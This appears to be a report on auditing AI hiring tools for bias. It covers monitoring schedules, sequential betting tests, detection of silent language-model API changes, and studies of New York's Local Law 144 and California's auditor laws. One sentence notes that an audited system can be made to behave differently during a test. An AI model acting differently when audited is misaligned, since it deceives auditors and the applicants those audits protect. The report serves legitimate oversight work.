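| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Continuous, under a written plan | Not yet in force |
| Colorado AI Act, impact assessments | Yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Repealed before it took effect |
| US federal agencies, 2024 White House memorandum on AI | Human review at least yearly and after significant changes | Replaced in 2025 by a memorandum that requires periodic review but sets no interval |

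In New York City, a bias audit is valid for one year from the date of the audit, not from the first use of the tool. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of an employment agency that has used a tool for six months, relying on an audit from ten months ago, and needs a new audit in two months. The rule sets no earlier deadline when a tool changes, so a company can comply while relying on an audit of an older version.

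California's rule does require businesses to update their privacy risk assessments after a material change. It applies to businesses covered by the state's privacy law that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring. Under the regulations from the state's privacy agency, a change is material if it creates new harms, makes existing ones worse or more likely, or weakens a safeguard (CPPA, 2026). Numerous consumer complaints can count as a material change. A business may consider unlawful discrimination among the harms, but the assessment does not require calculating selection rates. A vendor whose tool was trained on personal data must give its customers the facts they need for their own assessments. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

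The European duties for hiring and credit systems start in December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a system already on the market by then will generally be exempt until someone substantially modifies it, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An update to the résumé screener in 2028 could therefore bring new legal duties as well as new errors. Article 72 makes the provider responsible for monitoring, but Galdón-Clavell points out that much of the necessary data, such as who applied and who made the shortlist, belongs to the deployer. The vendor will probably ask the hiring company for this data.

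### How many applicants a test needs

A company can't usefully test more often than it collects enough data. Suppose a model used to advance 50 percent of both men and women, and after an update it advances only 40 percent of women. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

As in the two-sample test, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the selection rates and 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent level. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which means that the test would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. For rates of 0.50 and 0.40:

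n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 = 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, or about 390. Smaller gaps and rarer successes require many more people:

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 390 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 1,560 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | 6,700 |

An employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants a month needs about four months of data to detect the first of these gaps. With a single month of data, it would have only a 29 percent chance of finding the gap. When one group is much larger than the other, the smaller group needs about half as many people, or roughly 200 for the gap in the first row.

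New York's rule lets an employer use test data if it has too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The phrase is confusing because significance describes a result, and an audit of a fair model should usually find nothing significant. An audit needs enough statistical power to detect a gap worth worrying about, but one of the rule's examples calculates impact ratios for groups of only four applicants.

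### False alarms from repeated tests

The employer might decide to test every month anyway, so as not to wait. If the model is fair, each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in 12 independent tests is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. Each monthly test then counts as an alarm only if its p-value is below about 0.004, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5 percent. But this makes each test less sensitive. Detecting the fall from 50 to 40 percent with 80 percent power now takes about 670 people per group instead of 390, and each month still has only 100.

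Adding each month's applicants to the earlier ones doesn't solve the problem either, because ordinary tests repeated on a growing sample also raise too many false alarms. After ten tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent.

### Testing by betting

Sequential tests, like the betting test for crowd audits, keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5 percent no matter how often the auditor looks at the data. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) develops such a test for fairness audits, based on an imaginary sceptic who bets against the model.

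The sceptic starts with a stake of 1. Each round compares one man and one woman who applied for the same job, and the sceptic bets a fifth of the stake that the model favours men:

- if only the man advances, the stake grows by a fifth (× 1.2)
- if only the woman advances, it shrinks by a fifth (× 0.8)
- if both advance or neither does, it stays the same

If the model treats men and women alike, the two unequal results are equally likely, so the bet is fair and a sceptic can't make money on average. A sceptic who turned 1 into 20 more than once in 20 attempts would make money on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The auditor can therefore check the stake every day and flag the model if it reaches 20.

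Suppose the model advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women. In 300 pairs, about 90 will have only the man advancing and 60 only the woman. The stake becomes 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5. The employer with 100 applicants of each sex a month would wait about three months on average for the alarm, though an unlucky run could take much longer. If the women's rate fell to 30 percent, the alarm would come after about 100 pairs, or one month. A fixed test after four months would find that gap three months later.

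With a fixed bet, the sceptic's stake will typically have shrunk to about 0.02 after 400 pairs from a fair model. If the model then became unfair, the sceptic would need about 400 more pairs to get back to 1. Chugg and colleagues avoid most of this loss by adjusting the size of each bet to the results so far, so the sceptic bets little while the model looks fair.

The researchers compared their betting method with ordinary batch tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Uncorrected batch tests occasionally detected unfairness sooner, but only with false alarm rates above 50 percent. Corrected batch tests were usually slower than betting. In another experiment, when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, betting still generally detected the problem sooner than the corrected tests.

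Their method may miss a gap that opens and soon closes again. It also tests for any difference at all, so with enough data it will eventually raise an alarm about a gap too small to matter. The auditor can set a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, but a real gap of 10 points then takes roughly four times as long to detect.

### Watching several groups

An auditor who watches ten groups has ten chances of a false alarm. The usual correction multiplies the threshold by the number of groups, so each stake has to reach 200 instead of 20. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) shows that this discards useful evidence when the model treats many groups badly. If each of the ten stakes has grown to only 1.35, none is near 200, but their product is about 20.

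Multiplying the ten stakes works badly when the model fails only one group, because small losses on the other nine reduce the product. Averaging the stakes works better in that case. Bharti and colleagues therefore combine the two methods, which makes the test fast when many groups are affected and about as fast as the usual correction when only a few are.

Multiplying stakes also requires the groups' results to be independent. They aren't if the auditor compares every group with the same white men, since an unusually successful month for white men would make all the other groups look worse. Averaging is valid even without independence. With either method, an alarm shows that something is wrong, but the auditor still has to find out which group it concerns.

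### Adaptive audits

Monitoring uses whatever cases arrive, whereas an adaptive audit targets likely failures. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested their betting method for adaptive audits in two experiments.

One test used 448 difficult science questions, with simulated errors concentrated in chemistry. To pass, the model needed 85 percent accuracy in every group that made up at least 5 percent of the questions. An auditor who already knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 questions to show that the model failed. Software that had to learn where to look needed more questions, but did much better than sampling evenly across subjects, which often led to a pass despite the model's serious weakness.

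The other experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent in its worst category. Eleven of the 28 categories fell below a standard of 83 percent. The auditing software started without accuracy figures for any category, but it learned to sample mostly from the weak ones.

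Declaring a pass takes longer than declaring a failure. The auditor sets a search budget in advance, which was 40 cases in the main experiments, and a larger budget makes the audit stricter. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably declare a pass before using up the budget.

The evidence has some gaps. The errors in the science experiment were artificial, all the searches were automated, and the groups were topics and categories of information, not groups of people. Zhou and colleagues leave tests with human auditors to future work. The method also assumes that the model stays the same during the audit, so an auditor has to start again if the vendor updates it.

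### Detecting a language model's unannounced changes

A company that uses a language model over the internet may not know when the model changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (particular models offered by particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something has changed.

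One study found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download, and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints it tracked. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one of these added that it makes changes regularly. The study's method costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods, but only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on a large marketplace disclosed the probabilities it needs.

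*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's ordinary answers. It uses prompts on which two possible next words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model changes how often each appears. Over 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, it detected lasting changes in eight. The provider's public change log confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected customers to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost between about $0.50 and $2.20 a year, depending on the model's price. The method found suitable prompts on 78 percent of the 131 endpoints tested, and it fails if the provider hides the start of the model's output, as some do with reasoning models.

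Neither method shows whether a change affects fairness. A detected change may come from a new model or only from new hardware. An alert is a reason to rerun the paired tests.

### A schedule for the hiring model

The hiring company receives about 1,500 applications from men and 1,500 from women each month. The costs below are illustrative and assume staff time costs $80 an hour.

| Check | When | Yearly cost | What would prompt an early full audit |
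|---|---|---|---|
| Record the model version, the cut-off and the mix of applicants | Weekly | 25 hours, $2,000 | An unannounced version, or a large change in who applies |
| Betting tests on six comparisons between groups | Daily, by software | 60 hours, $4,800 | A stake reaches 240 |
| Review complaints | Monthly | 24 hours, $1,920 | Three credible complaints with the same apparent cause |
| Interview 200 randomly chosen rejected applicants | Six months after each full audit | 150 hours, $12,000 | Interviewers judge significantly more of one group suitable |
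| Full audit | Yearly | 300 hours, $24,000, plus the outside auditor's fee | |

The six comparisons cover sex, age and four ethnic groups. The company bets in both directions in each, because favouring women is unlawful too. That makes 12 bets, so the threshold is 12 × 20 = 240. If the selection rate for women fell from 50 to 40 percent, the alarm would come after about 540 pairs, or 11 days. For an ethnic group with 150 applicants a month, it would take about three and a half months. The yearly audit should therefore focus most on small groups, where monitoring is slowest.

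When a stake reaches 240, someone should spend an hour checking for a data error, such as a form that stopped recording sex. If the data are sound, the early audit begins. The company also restarts the bets whenever it installs a new version, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent for each version.

If the company recruits in New York City, it should start the next full audit about nine months after the last one. The work takes weeks, and the company must stop using the tool if a year passes before the new audit is finished.

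### A schedule for the language model

Suppose the recruiters use a language model for summaries, salary suggestions and rejection letters, and the vendor updates it without notice. The company should first ask for a fixed version. Many vendors offer one, though they eventually retire it. If the company can't get one, it has to check for changes itself.

| Check | When | Yearly cost | What would prompt an early full audit |
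|---|---|---|---|
| Change detection | Hourly, by software | About $2, plus 8 hours to set up, $640 | Nothing by itself, but a change prompts paired tests the same day |
| Paired tests with 1,000 résumés for each of the three tasks | Monthly, and after each detected change | 90 hours and $675 in fees, about $7,900 | The same gap appears again with new résumés |
| Read a sample of the recruiters' prompts | Every three months | 32 hours, $2,560 | Recruiters have started using the model for another decision about applicants |
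| Full audit | Yearly | 150 hours, $12,000 | |

The fees come to about $15 per task, assuming 2,100 requests, including some repeats, at $3 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $12 per million written. Nearly all the cost is staff time, much of it spent grading letters and summaries.

With 12 monthly rounds and three more after detected changes, the company would run 45 tests a year. At the 5 percent significance level, a fair model would have a 90 percent chance of failing at least one of them. The company therefore repeats any failed test on new résumés and counts the gap only if it is significant again and in the same direction. This reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 5 percent.

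The change detector has to use the same service as the recruiters. If they use the vendor's chat application, the vendor can change its hidden instructions without changing the model that programmers access directly. In 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok went wrong three times on the social network X because somebody had changed its hidden instructions. If the detector can't run inside the application, the company should run its monthly paired tests in the application instead.

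After a change is detected, recruiters can keep using the model for summaries if they also read the résumés. They should not use it to set salaries until the new tests are finished, because an applicant who gets a low offer is unlikely to know that a model suggested the amount.

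## Whether audits change outcomes

The hiring company's audit schedule for its résumé screener costs about $45,000 a year in staff time, plus the outside auditor's fee. That money is well spent only if the audits lead the company to treat applicants better. Most of the evidence on mandatory audits comes from New York City, which in 2023 became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Colorado repealed its broader law before companies had to comply.

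### What Local Law 144 requires

The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city must do three things:

- have an independent auditor examine the tool every year
- publish a summary of the audit on its website, with impact ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two
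- notify applicants in advance that it uses the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses

The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one that lasts all year could cost up to $547,500.

Local Law 144 does not set a passing score. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.40 can publish that figure and keep using the tool unchanged without breaking this law, though it may be breaking other discrimination laws. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. The notice to applicants must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

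Many tools also fall outside the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. A company that interviews whoever scores highest on a screener therefore needs an audit. Another company using the same screener doesn't need one if it says that the score counts for 30 percent of its decision and the recruiter's own reading for 40 percent.

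For tools that give scores, the audit reports the share of each group above the median score, even if the employer uses a much higher cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, made up of 130 men and 70 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.54.

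### The search of 391 employers' websites

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked what the students found:

| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
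| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. Some of the 18 had posted the same report as their vendor, which left 13 different audits.

Even the figure of 18 may overstate how common published audits are among employers in general. The researchers drew their sample mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, but they added employers they had found in an earlier search for audits. That search had found 14 employers with audits, who could account for more than half of the 18. On the other hand, the students probably missed some documents. They clicked through an average of 19 pages when looking for an audit, and employers put the documents in various places, including page footers and lists of frequently asked questions.

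The other 373 employers may or may not have broken the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way that the law doesn't cover. It might also be waiting for an auditor, be unaware of the law, or have chosen not to publish an unfavourable audit. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

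The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though nobody outside the company knows why.

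Selective publication can make the tools on the market look better than they are. Suppose 60 of 100 tools have acceptable ratios. If employers publish half of the audits that found acceptable ratios and a twentieth of the others, the public sees 30 audits with acceptable ratios and two without, so 94 percent of the published audits show acceptable ratios.

A published ratio of 0.70 can help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination suit can cost an employer far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients not to publish their results.

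### What 116 published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. Several of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, and the team argues for stricter laws, but it published its data and code so others can check the results.

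In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. In the worst case, where all the unknown applicants belonged to the group being measured, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28 percent. Both figures are hypothetical, but they show that a published ratio above 0.8 is often weak evidence that the true ratio is above 0.8.

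The law lets an employer rely on an audit that combines data from several employers. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Nine of them advance half of each sex, and the tenth advances half of the men and a quarter of the women. In the pooled data, 50 percent of men and 47.5 percent of women advance, so the tenth employer could publish a ratio of 0.95 when its own ratio is 0.50. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports on HireVue's tools that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted, and think these reports probably draw on the same analyses. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it.

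In 16 percent of the reports, the auditor used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, and others used data in which every group had the same selection rate, so these audits don't show how the tool treats real people.

Under the law's definition, an impact ratio can't be above 1. But 54 percent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when looking for the highest rate. The date when the employer first used the tool is required, but 86 percent of the audits left it out.

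Despite all this, 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios involved race, or race combined with sex. The 53 percent is a share of audits, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial groups and all their combinations has 23 ratios. If 2 or 3 percent of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, around two in five audits will have at least one.

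The audits are least useful for judging whether anything improved. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some of the successors seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Employers often overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Few audits identified the version of the tool, so a better ratio in 2024 could have come from a better model, different applicants or a different choice of data.

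### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, city officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

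Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. They are called potential because nobody has investigated them fully. The city had taken the 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The lists left out companies that had published nothing, where the worst violations would be.

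The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect helpline would have received few complaints, because applicants who have seen neither a notice nor an audit seldom know that software was involved.

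In its reply, the city denied there was evidence of widespread violations and said it lacked the resources for more than a complaint-based approach. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, more technical help reviewing audits, and checks that employers renew their audits every year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why so few people complain, or to investigate all 17 potential problems.

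DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, and New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has become more aggressive in other areas. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged illegal fees, and a settlement of more than $5 million over food delivery workers' pay. Neither case involved a bias audit. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

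The comptroller's findings make it hard to judge compulsory audits from New York's experience. For two years, employers faced little risk if they ignored the law, so its poor record may be due more to weak enforcement than to audits themselves.

### Who pays the auditor and who picks the data

Local Law 144 defines an independent auditor as one with no financial stake in the employer or the tool. But the employer, or its vendor, still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts about how this arrangement worked in the law's first months.

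Many of the auditors had audited companies that were already their clients. Some also sold advice on fixing the problems they found, while others thought an auditor should never give advice. American law prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, because an auditor might go easy on a valuable client. The interviewees also knew of employers that had audited themselves, reasoning that a different department was independent enough.

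A client can influence an audit more through the choice of data than through the fee. One auditor said of a client's dataset that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor added that the firm would never do this, but the city's guidance barely covers how to sample. Vendors often held the data and were reluctant to share them. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because half of the population is. An audited party can also make a system look better to an auditor than it does to users, by selecting the cases or by making the system behave differently during the test.

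Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors in the 44 reports they collected, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced 56 percent of the reports. This concentration isn't necessarily bad, since these firms have more experience than newcomers, but it means that one firm's questionable method can affect many employers' results. DCI produced all the reports in which Gerchick and colleagues found duplicated results. It also employs Timko and Schmidt, whose account of the comptroller's report ends by inviting readers to hire the firm.

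The best evidence on whether payment matters comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues reported on an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random part of the sample, the researchers changed the rules:

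- The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report that a factory complied when it had not, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

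The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. Gujarat also had a legal pollution limit and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding it. In New York, honest auditors would produce more accurate ratios, but employers would still be free to ignore the results. Pollution audits are also easier to check, because an inspector can repeat a reading in an hour, while checking a hiring audit requires access to the applicants' records.

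The hiring company can copy part of the experiment without waiting for a new law. It can agree on a fixed fee before the work starts, give the auditor every decision from the audit period instead of a sample, and pay a second firm to recalculate some of the results. It can also buy advice on fixing problems from someone other than the auditor.

### California's laws on auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set rules for them but don't require any company to hire one.

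AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 only those on it may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists their duties. Auditors must give the client a signed report. They may not take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or seek a job with the client during the audit. A stricter earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the 12 months before. People can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the register.

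SB 813 sets up a second tier of auditors, called "independent verification organizations", with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency must publish the criteria for designating them by 2028. The law lets them charge the company they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). So California regulates the fee but lets the company choose its auditor, which is the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced.

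An early version of SB 813 would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This change is sensible because a company that could buy legal protection with a certificate would have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

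Neither law is mainly about bias. SB 813 doesn't mention it, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents the law as a voluntary framework for safety. The law may still cover bias audits. It defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law, and California's employment rules forbid discrimination by automated systems. An audit of how the hiring company monitors its screener under those rules would probably be covered. An audit that only calculates impact ratios is less clearly covered, because California doesn't require employers to calculate them.

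In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 813* (2026) that California had enacted none of the several bills proposing compulsory independent audits. The new laws could make compulsory audits easier to introduce, since the state will have a list of auditors and some rules for them. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit".

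### Public audits that led to repairs

The clearest case of an audit that changed a product is the 2018 study of programs that classified faces as male or female. Its authors gave the three companies their results before publication and then named them publicly. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini ran the test again in August 2018 on the same set of photographs, which showed 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. They also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

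| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions of their programs within seven months. The programs' overall error rates also fell, so the companies hadn't closed the gap by making them worse for everyone else. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, had error rates close to those it had found.

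The comparison suggests that the audit had an effect, but it was not an experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's error rates earlier, so those may have been falling too. The three named companies knew what kind of photographs the researchers used and may have improved more on those than on others. Amazon disputed the test. A lower error rate also doesn't always resolve concerns about a feature. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering gender classification because it considered the risk of misuse too high.

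Other public audits have had similar effects. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, American Airlines' booking system, which travel agents used in the 1980s, listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended this to Congress, saying it was why the airline had built the system, and regulators later restricted the practice. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter ran its own tests, which confirmed a bias, and stopped cropping most photos automatically.

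These cases are famous because the audits led to changes. An audit that a company ignored is less likely to make the news or attract a follow-up study, so nobody knows how often public audits succeed. Face classification was also unusually easy to fix, because everyone agreed on the right answer for each photograph, the companies controlled their own programs, and an update reached every customer at once. By contrast, an employer with a biased résumé screener often doesn't know which rejected applicants were suitable, and it has to persuade a vendor to fix the screener.

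The researchers chose the photographs, published every company's results side by side and later tested again. By contrast, under New York's Local Law 144, the employer picks the auditor and often the data, posts the result somewhere on its own website and may replace it a year later.

### Records against false assurance

Defenders of New York's law say that even a weak audit has useful effects. Wright and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the law, think it is most likely to work by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients went through stages, from insisting that they must have sent the wrong data to accepting the result. Others said that an audit gave a company, for the first time, a single document about an AI system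 that staff outside the technical team could read and question. One described the law as a flawed first attempt that would make later attempts better.

The published audits have also been useful to outsiders. Without them, Gerchick and colleagues could not have shown how much data was missing, and the comptroller could not have shown that the city's reviews were poor.

The case that audits change outcomes rests mostly on what auditors and employers say about themselves, and auditors have a commercial interest in the law. Nobody has counted how many employers repaired a tool because of an audit. The employer that stopped using its tools in New York may not have reduced discrimination, because the recruiters who replaced the software may be more biased. Wright and colleagues conclude that the law's design prevents researchers from telling whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased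 it or made it harder to monitor.

Critics worry that a weak audit does harm by reassuring people. Gerchick and colleagues give several examples. One audit used only test data, and its dashboard marked every result green, for "clear". A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were not influenced by any biases, but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. When the law took effect, some news reports said that companies would have to prove their software wasn't sexist or racist, which the law has never required.

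An employer that believes a tool "passed" its audit may skip its own tests, and an applicant who believes it may not complain. No one has directly measured how often this happens, so critics of audits have as little evidence about behaviour as defenders do. The critics have much stronger evidence about the claims themselves, because anyone can compare the word "passed" with the number of applicants whose race is missing from the data.

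On balance, the defenders are right that publishing counts is better than publishing nothing, and the critics are right to object to bare verdicts. An impact ratio of 0.83 is poor evidence of fairness when race is unknown for 60 percent of applicants, but publishing both figures gives a regulator or a buyer something to ask about. A certificate showing only that the tool passed hides the missing data and discourages questions about it.

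An audit's effect also depends on whether anyone has to act on it. Amsterdam's officials shelved their welfare model after a trial because they had decided beforehand to test it and had the power to stop it. New York's law gives nobody that power, but an employer there can still write its own rule, as the hiring company did when it named a person who could suspend the screener and set a deadline for the repair.
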